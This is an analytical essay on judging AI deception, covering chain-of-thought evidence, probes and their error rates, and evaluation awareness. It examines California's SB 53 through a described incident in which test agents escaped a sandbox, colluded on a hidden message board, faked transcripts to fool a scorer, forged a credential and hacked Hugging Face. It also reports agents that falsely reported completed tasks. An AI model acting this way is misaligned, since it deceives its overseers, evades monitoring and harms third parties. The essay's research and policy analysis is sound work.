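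A chain of thought can also be very informative. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving, from the same institute, trained 13 versions of two open-weight models to hide something. One version assumes that its user is female and denies knowing the user's gender. In its chain of thought, it writes that it knows she is female and should deny knowing this. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about her trip to the bakery, the model uses the feminine forms. It acts on a belief that it denies having, which is better evidence of the belief than a statement would be. On new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, the versions built on the newer model showed the assumption in 78% of cases.

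A second AI model then read the transcripts and judged which answers were lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only runs in which the chain of thought made the hidden belief clear. They acknowledge that this favoured a judge that reads the chain of thought. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would catch lies that leave no trace there.

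Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that an explicit statement of intent to deceive is generally unambiguous. They add that current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, which gives investigators a temporary advantage. A chain of thought that sets out a plan to mislead is fairly strong evidence of intent. The absence of such a plan is already only weak evidence of honesty, and it will become weaker as models do more of their computation without text.

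A developer can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence by training on it. Summerfield and colleagues cite work suggesting that models penalised for what their reasoning revealed learned to reveal less. A law that makes the chain of thought evidence against the developer should also address whether the developer may train it to look innocent. Anyone else who wants to use the evidence needs the developer's logs with the original text, since a summary could omit the sentence that matters.

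### Probes and their error rates

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property such as dishonesty from a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes as it processes each word. Researchers record this activity while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, train the probe to tell them apart, and choose a score above which it flags an answer as dishonest. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues found that such probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights. The probes were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion weights, and over 90% of the time on versions that reason before answering.

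An accuracy figure does not show how often a probe wrongly flags an honest model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported both rates in 2025: their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of harmless ones. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they found that one line of the published code set the alarm threshold differently from the published description. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

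The probe did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training than on models that were only instructed to lie. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the instructed models but 0.52, barely better than guessing, on the models Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues also built a probe that reads a model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie?" That probe's score fell from 0.81 on the instructed models to 0.65 on the trained ones.

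Cooney and colleagues distinguish two possible uses of lie detectors. The less demanding is to help auditors find problems, which a detector could do even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. The more demanding is to support confident claims about what a model believes, which they consider well out of reach. A regulator could already use a mediocre probe to choose which transcripts to read first, but it would need a detector that meets the more demanding standard to make a finding, with legal consequences, that a model had lied.

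To use a probe, a regulator needs the model's weights or a developer willing to run the probe and disclose how it set the threshold. In practice, a regulator without the developer's cooperation can probe only open-weight models.

### Examples whose answer is already known

Smith and colleagues object to how researchers validate deception detectors. Measuring a detector's error rate requires examples correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. But labelling an example as deceptive requires a claim about what the model believed and was trying to achieve, which is what the detector was supposed to detect.

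They give several reasons why existing labels may be wrong. A response that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. One way to investigate is to see whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical, and researchers can try similar variations on a model. The model may also be playing a role. In one test, a model acts as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as an author would in a story.

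A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini stuck to this claim so firmly that they think it may have believed it. If it did, "I am Qwen" was a mistake. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

In another test, a user claimed to be building a biological weapon and demanded a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. Google's Gemma model often gave a wrong letter, which would count as deception. But it then explained that it had done so deliberately to frustrate the user, and a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit that.

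Cooney and colleagues faced the same circularity. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and for most of them found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. To be surer of their labels, they relied on lies that were visible in the chain of thought, which made their test favour the judge that reads it.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by labeling what the model did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase, and compared their final reports with the record of what they had done. One agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the file was unreadable. The agent wrote a text file, gave it the original file's name, sent it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher for completing the task than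 an agent that admitted the problem.

Zhang and colleagues say that their label "deceptive" describes observable reporting rather than subjective intent. Their definition still includes something close to knowledge, which anyone with the log can check. A report counts as concealment only if the log shows that the agent had already received the fact it left out. A result that arrives in one step can count as known only from the next step onwards.

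Labels based on conduct don't distinguish lying from carelessness. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowed searches, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The report was false, but it could have been either a lie or a summary of what the model had planned to do. A probe trained on such labels learns to detect misleading reports, whatever the reason for them.

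### Repetition

A model that makes the same mistake every time seems more likely to be pursuing something than one that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided the model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 as the mistakes become inconsistent.

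Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was true even between longer and shorter responses to the same question. Sonnet 4's answer to a question about being disconnected changed nearly every time. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent, and possibly less.

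Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They tested models from 2025 on tasks with clear right answers, which are needed to define bias. They also believe that the training objectives in their tasks were not seriously wrong. Where an objective is wrong, they worry that consistent error would dominate as models improve.

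Consistency is poor evidence of intent by itself. With the original instructions, Gemini failed to comply immediately in 93% of the shutdown runs, and a change of wording removed most of that. Inconsistency is also poor evidence against intent. Suppose a model either reports honestly, which scores 1, or lies, which scores 0, and it is honest in a share $p$ of its runs. If error is the squared distance from 1, the average error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the average error, equals $p$. A model that lies once in a hundred runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, even if it calculated every lie carefully.

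Repeating a scenario reveals more about a model's motive when investigators can find out how the runs in which it lied differ from the others. To do this, they need enough runs, the right version of the model and a faithful copy of the situation, but they don't need access to the model's weights.

### Models that treat the situation as a test

Most of this evidence comes from situations that researchers invented, and a model may respond to signs that a situation is artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The DeepMind team used an AI judge, with human checks on a sample, to look for it in Gemini's chain of thought. Without an advance warning, 33% of the non-compliant runs included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. With the warning, far fewer runs were non-compliant, but 89% of those included the same speculation. A participant in the study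 compared the set-up to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and most players would assume that the voice was part of the puzzle.

These percentages do not prove that suspicion caused the resistance. To prove it, one would also need to know how often the same speculation appeared in the runs where Gemini complied.

Smith and colleagues found signs of the same problem in MASK, a widely used honesty test. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the test's prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They note that asking this question may make a model suspicious.

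A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, making the test understate the danger, or it might play along with a dramatic scenario, making the test overstate it. Suspicion also affects whether a false statement counts as deception. If Gemini represents the President as a character in a story, it has nobody to mislead, though the same words to a real official could be a lie. The investigator therefore has to know what situation the model thought it was in before applying a conclusion about intent from the test to an incident.

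Summerfield and colleagues think even "awareness" is too strong a word. Models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations, but this is a skill at sorting text. A program can similarly distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing where its own computer is.

### The lesson from the chimpanzees

This is part of their wider critique of research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not want. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and such anecdotes persuaded many scientists that she was making sentences. Herbert Terrace, who was teaching a chimpanzee called Nim, then reviewed video recordings of the sessions and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the signs they hoped to see.

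Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the work on scheming: too many anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and talk of beliefs and wishes that the results don't support. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 is said to have hired a worker through TaskRabbit and claimed to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also propose an innocent version of the shutdown experiments, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. The model may well waver between the two, but nobody would take this as evidence of a threat to humanity.

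Researchers who study scheming have some good answers. Palisade ran 100,000 trials with systematic changes to the prompt, which is much more than an anecdote. The paper on an earlier experiment, in which a model traded on inside information and then lied to its manager about it, describes the result as an existence proof, not an estimate of how often this happens. An existence proof matters if a single occurrence could do great harm.

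Smith and colleagues share much of the caution about describing AI systems as having beliefs, but they would keep the vocabulary. They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it does, and that strategic deception is hard to discuss at all without such terms. This seems right for research, where bad predictions eventually show up, but a regulator who has to decide about a single event has fewer chances to be corrected.

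The complaint about anecdotes is also harder to answer outside the laboratory. An incident is an anecdote because it happened once, in circumstances nobody designed. Investigators have to construct control conditions afterwards, which they can do only if the company has kept the model and the logs.

### Rare deception and false alarms

Even a detector with low, known error rates can be wrong most of the time when it flags a run as deceptive. Suppose a company runs an agent 1 million times and 100 of the runs are deceptive. Its detector catches 95% of the deceptive runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 95 deceptive runs and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,094 flags will be correct.

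The detector is still useful, because a flagged run has about a 1 in 106 chance of being deceptive, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a run picked at random. But somebody has to read the flagged transcripts, and at ten minutes each that would take one person roughly a year of full-time work.

A second detector with the same error rates would leave about 90 true flags and 100 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably would not be, because an innocent feature that makes a run look suspicious to one detector may do the same to the other.

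The assumed detection rate is also generous. With its threshold corrected, the probe that Cooney and colleagues rebuilt caught 73.2% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, 73 of the 10,072 flags in the illustration would be correct. The probe's median balanced accuracy on the trained liars was 0.52. If false alarms stayed at 1%, it would catch only 5% of the deceptive runs, and 5 of 10,004 flags would be correct.

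A rule could require a company to report every flag, but the regulator would then receive thousands of false accusations a month. It could instead require reports only of confirmed deception, but what the company reported would then depend on how it confirms deception.

### What each investigator could establish

The table applies to a developer that has kept full records, an outside auditor that has received the logs, the weights and the right version of the model from the developer, and a regulator that has only published material and the public version of a closed model.

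| Question | Developer | Auditor with access | Regulator without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Can establish it from the logs | Can establish it, if the logs are complete | Can see only the outward effects and the company's account |
| Which circumstances changed its behaviour? | Can rerun the incident with one fact altered | Can do the same independently | Can test an approximate copy of the situation, perhaps on a different version |
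| What did its chain of thought say? | Can read all of it | Can read what the developer has preserved | Can read only what the company releases |
| Does its internal activity resemble lying? | Can run probes, with doubtful results for lies learned in training | Can run probes and check the threshold | Cannot examine it |
| How often does it behave this way? | Can measure it in tests and estimate it in real use | Can do both, if the developer shares data on real use | Can measure it only in its own tests |
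| Did it intend to deceive? | Can make a reasoned inference, with an interest in the answer | Can make the same inference without that interest | Can infer it only from outward conduct |

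## California's reporting duty for deceptive models

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has required developers to report certain deceptions by AI models since January 2026. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and hacked another company. A state official later said that the event fell short of what developers must report. The difficulty of proving deception was probably not the main reason.

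### What developers must report

SB 53 covers general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, whether or not the developer has released them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
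- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or certain other crimes with no meaningful human oversight.

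The developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain these reports, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

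Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that late amendments limited "certain categories" of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Deception is now the only kind that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. The committee described the reporting system as a way to identify potential harms before they become catastrophes. Identifying them early therefore depends mostly on the deception category, the only one that depends on what a model was trying to do.

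### Five elements

A developer has to report under the deception category only if every part of the category's definition is satisfied.

| Words of the statute | What somebody has to establish | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| "uses deceptive techniques" | The model misled, or tried to mislead | Mental if deception requires knowledge and purpose, factual if a falsified record is enough |
| "against the frontier developer" | The developer was the target | Factual if it means whoever was misled, mental if it means whoever the model was trying to mislead |
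| "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | The deception was a means of getting round them | Mental, because "to" expresses a purpose |
| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | The developer had not set up a test to provoke it | Factual, though it depends on what the test's designers wanted |
| "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | The event is evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely | Predictive |

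The word "techniques" allows a partly behavioural reading. A falsified log might count as a deceptive technique even if nobody knows why the model produced it. But the purpose of the deception would still matter because of the word "to".

The exclusion for evaluations also depends on a purpose, but it is the purpose of the people who designed the test, who have left documents and can testify. The exclusion makes sense because researchers who set out to provoke deception would otherwise have to report it whenever they succeeded. But it removes a lot from the reporting duty. The committee's examples of models evading oversight, which included GPT-4's message to the TaskRabbit worker and a Claude model's threat to blackmail an engineer, all came from research settings. A developer that saw the same behavior in a test designed to produce it would not have to report it.

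### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken in the specified way, which they did not intend.

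Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

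OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents began accessing the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and the next day it connected this activity to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

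### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI first said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* contrasts this with METR's conclusion in August that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. OpenAI was not checking how agents obtained their flags, so submitting a generated flag would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and assumed from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool this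 check.

This is close to the kind of experiment that Ward and colleagues' definition of intent requires. Many of the agents attacked even though they already had the answers, so they cannot have attacked only to get the answers.

OpenAI's later account is compatible with METR's but less specific. Its technical report calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Small (2026) reports in *Entrepreneur* that OpenAI also called the behaviour "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not want. Everyone agrees that the agents were cheating, but whether they meant to steal answers or to disguise a cheat matters under SB 53. An agent that steals answers need not deceive its developer until it submits them, whereas an agent that studies the scorer to disguise a cheat is already preparing to deceive the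 developer's test. METR's account therefore brings the incident closer to the statutory definition than OpenAI's first account did.

It also shows how hard it is to assign one motive to 700 agents. One agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it was supposed to break into, and seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. Others recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in because they thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". The statute refers to what "a frontier model" does and has no rule for combining the purposes of many copies of it.

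METR had better evidence than outsiders usually get, including about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. But many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis. The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so nobody could repeat the incident with one fact changed, which would have been the best test of either account.

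### Applying the definition

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the definition soon after OpenAI's announcement. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, since they had tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and at that point nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

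The case for this element looks much stronger after METR's findings in August. Agents built a tool that made their transcripts show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, contain faked entries, although the faked entries it found were all small tests of the tool. One agent considered writing its own log "with sanitized fake trajectory". A plan like this in a chain of thought is strong evidence of deception.

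It is less clear that the deception was "against the frontier developer". In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to trick the automated scorer, never people. A scorer run by OpenAI could count as OpenAI here, just as lying to a company's expenses software is a way of lying to the company. If the target has to be a person, the agents' direct intent doesn't meet this requirement. Faked entries would also mislead any employee who read the transcript, but under Ward and colleagues' definition that was a side effect, because the agents would have had the same reason to fake the entries even if no human were ever going to read them. The statute doesn't specify whether a side effect is enough.

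One agent made a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it an innocuous description. The agent was trying to mislead Hugging Face, so this clearly falls outside the definition, which covers only deception of the developer.

The agents got round OpenAI's controls, but mostly by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception. The faked transcripts were deceptive, but their purpose was to pass the test. A strict reader could therefore find both deception and subversion in July without finding that the agents used deception to subvert controls. A reader who interprets the law more broadly could treat the scorer as monitoring, since the agents thought it would check how they had behaved. An incident in June may be a better case. An agent on an earlier run of the same test gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service by submitting a forged credential.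 This looks like deception used to subvert a control, if giving a server a false credential counts as deception.

The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment and, as far as anyone knows, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The instructions also restricted each agent to one weakness in one program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that OpenAI designed the test to produce them.

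Arnold and Llerena think the catastrophic-risk element would be the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion caused limited financial harm and injured nobody, so they consider it far from an event with more than 50 casualties. They accept that autonomous hacking ability raises the stakes of what a model does, but say most other AI improvements do too.

There is a reasonable argument that the incident did increase catastrophic risk. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and escapes from a developer's control, and the agents did both at once. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely in June could well think it more likely after reading about 700 agents attacking a company together. But the statute gives no way to decide whether the increase is material. If a developer's estimate for the coming year rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000,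 the risk has doubled but is still small. The statute also doesn't specify whose estimate counts or what earlier date to compare it with. Large developers define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish, so in practice the developer would probably rely on its own estimate.

### What kept the incident out

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a committee hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither official is reported to have said which requirement the hack failed to meet. "Threshold" sounds more like a reference to the amount of harm or risk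 than to deception, but a single word is weak evidence, and Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about the faked transcripts.

In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that developers have to disclose only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Three of the four kinds of incident do require such harm, so the Hugging Face intrusion falls outside them. But the deception category does not require harm, and it excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", so KQED's account does not explain why that category did not apply.

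The most likely reason is the catastrophic-risk element. Even if a perfect lie detector had shown that all 700 agents were trying to deceive OpenAI, someone would still have had to conclude that the event demonstrated a materially higher chance of mass casualties or enormous losses. The state has not published its reasoning, so this is an inference from the law's wording and from Arnold and Llerena's analysis. If legislators had left out the risk element, the result would have depended on the mental elements, namely whether tricking a scorer is deception "against the frontier developer" and whether the agents faked their transcripts in order to subvert anything.

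Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but that the work was not finished.

### Who decides

Under SB 53, the developer decides whether an event at its own company was a critical safety incident. It has to give the state its reasons only if it decides that the event was one. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the state may never learn that there was a decision to make. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

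In practice, someone at the company has to notice that the reporting duty might apply. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using an internal service as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communications, and that in hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster reaction. Staff who are trying to keep a service running are unlikely to ask whether an agent has used deceptive techniques within the meaning of a statute.

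Anyone can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office only has to review reports from developers. The definition also makes it difficult for outsiders to report anything useful. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it couldn't yet identify the agent's developer and had no way of knowing whether the agent had deceived that developer. When a model deceives its developer, the developer is the main witness and may have reasons not to report the deception.

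The protection for employees is the most promising exception. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that the company has broken the law and have "reasonable cause" to believe it. Courts know how to apply that objective standard to a person. The statute also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Good faith is also a state of mind, but it is the company's rather than the model's, and lawyers can look for evidence of it in emails and testimony.

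The 15-day deadline also depends on what counts as discovering an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a deadline counted from then would have fallen on 4 August. METR received most of its transcripts on its third visit, on 15 and 16 August. If a developer "discovers" an incident when it learns what its agents did, it might have to classify their motives before anyone has read the evidence. If it discovers the incident only when it concludes that the agents were deceptive, a company that investigates slowly gets more time, and one that never investigates their motives may never have to report. The option to amend a filed report does not help if the developer never files one. Arnold and Llerena object to this sequence because reporting is meant to produce the information that a developer currently needs to decide whether to report.

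OpenAI told the public about the intrusion well within the 15 days. Its voluntary disclosures contain far more than the statute would have required, so the missing report made little difference to the state in this case. The bigger concern is incidents that nobody announces. Mission Local cites a Reuters investigation that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, when autonomous agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

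Voluntary investigation also has limits. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI not to assess the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have the motives behind the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. That would improve access to the evidence, but somebody would still have to decide whether fooling a scorer counts as deceiving a company.

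California's legislators paid more attention to outside verification when they defined which companies SB 53 covers. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The current definitions use computing power and, for large developers, annual revenue above $500 million. An auditor with the company's records can check both figures. The department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, and nothing in the statute sets the same aim for that definition.

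### OpenAI's proposal

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its central request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, is that developers be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defines these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

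The proposed definition has no mental element, so it would cover the Hugging Face intrusion whether the agents' aim was to get the answers or to understand the scorer, and even if they had no aim at all. Nobody would need to predict a catastrophe, and the event could count even if it happened during a test. Outsiders could also verify much more of what the definition requires. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, and it knows better than OpenAI what was confidential.

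But OpenAI's main definition would miss much of what the current text is meant to cover. If an agent falsifies its logs so that its developer cannot see what it is doing, and no other company is involved, no third party's controls are at risk. OpenAI's request about internal security would cover some of these cases, but OpenAI framed it as a call for better protection and did not define an incident. The proposal therefore makes more sense as an addition to the deception category than as a replacement for it. Even in its main request, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor, so legislators would still have to require developers to report what they find.

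The word "could" may also make the definition too broad. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to break into a simulated company, and the same actions could bypass a real company's controls. Without a further limit, a developer might have to treat every good score as a potential serious incident.

OpenAI has an interest in how people see the proposal. It opposed SB 1047 and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. The Next Web also reports a journalist's cynical reading that the company gets to advertise its unreleased models' hacking ability and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group whose sister organisation sponsored the bill, mocked the company's account of its past support. He still welcomed the request, because the idea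 that a model can be dangerous before its release is new to policymakers.

Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI. They think that deception or loss of control should each be enough to require a report, but that companies should also report other events, including those that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposed a security failure. They argue that such a broad duty is manageable because each report is so short. That is persuasive about the companies' workload, but the state would need enough staff to read the reports.

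### Whether the law has changed

The legislature does not appear to have adopted OpenAI's proposal. Its session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI published the proposal, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the remaining bills, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

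Newsom signed two related laws in September. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework". An independent auditor with full access to a developer's logs might well find incidents that the developer had missed or chosen to overlook. But the auditor would have to apply the same definition, including its requirements about deception and catastrophic risk.

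### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident as SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena. Their definitions therefore share the weaknesses of California's, although The Next Web describes the two laws as having stronger requirements. A developer that decides a faked transcript was not "against" it would reach the same conclusion under all three laws. If California alone corrected its definition, developers would have to classify the same event under two different tests.

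Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would define scheming in federal law. If a court read the word as researchers do, it would have to establish the system's goals as well as whether it had deceived anyone. The Hugging Face agents would be hard to classify. They were covert and strategic, and OpenAI clearly did not want them to attack anybody, but they were pursuing a passing score on a test that OpenAI had told them to take.

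## Crimes that require intent when no person meant the act

The main federal hacking law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), protects federal computers, bank computers and computers connected to the internet, as Doyle (2010) explained to Congress in *Cybercrime*. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Apparently no human intended OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, but they did.

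### Which word governs what

A single hacking offence can include several terms about a person's mental state, each applying to a different fact. Under the defence-secrets offence in *18 USC § 1030*, a person must have "knowingly accessed" a computer, had "reason to believe" that the information could be used to injure the United States, and "willfully" passed it on. Someone can have reason to believe a thing without believing it, so that requirement depends less on the person's actual thoughts than the other two do.

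These are the offences most relevant to a runaway agent:

| Offence | Mental state for the access or transmission | Mental state for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | None for obtaining the information |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knowing access without authorisation, with intent to defraud | None beyond the intended fraud |
| Damage by transmission, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program or command | Intentional damage |
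| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness about the damage |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | None |

The reckless-damage offence, (a)(5)(B), requires recklessness only for the damage, and applies only to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". Some lawyers nevertheless suggest that a company could commit it just by running a dangerous test. An article on Mondaq (2026) about the July break-ins quotes the access requirement, but also says that the offence has "a built-in recklessness standard" and that a company which deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a network connection open could face charges.

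Suppose a man breaks into a hospital's server to read his neighbour's file, knowing that his method might crash the server. If it does, he has committed this offence, even though he hoped it wouldn't. If he had carelessly run a program that got into the server when he didn't mean it to, he would not have committed the offence, however much damage the program did.

The Mondaq article relies on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that copied itself between computers. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines across the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage, because the law at the time required intent only for the access. The article points out that the program caused the damage without further direction from him. But Morris had designed it to enter computers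 he had no right to use, so he intended the access even if he could not have listed the machines.

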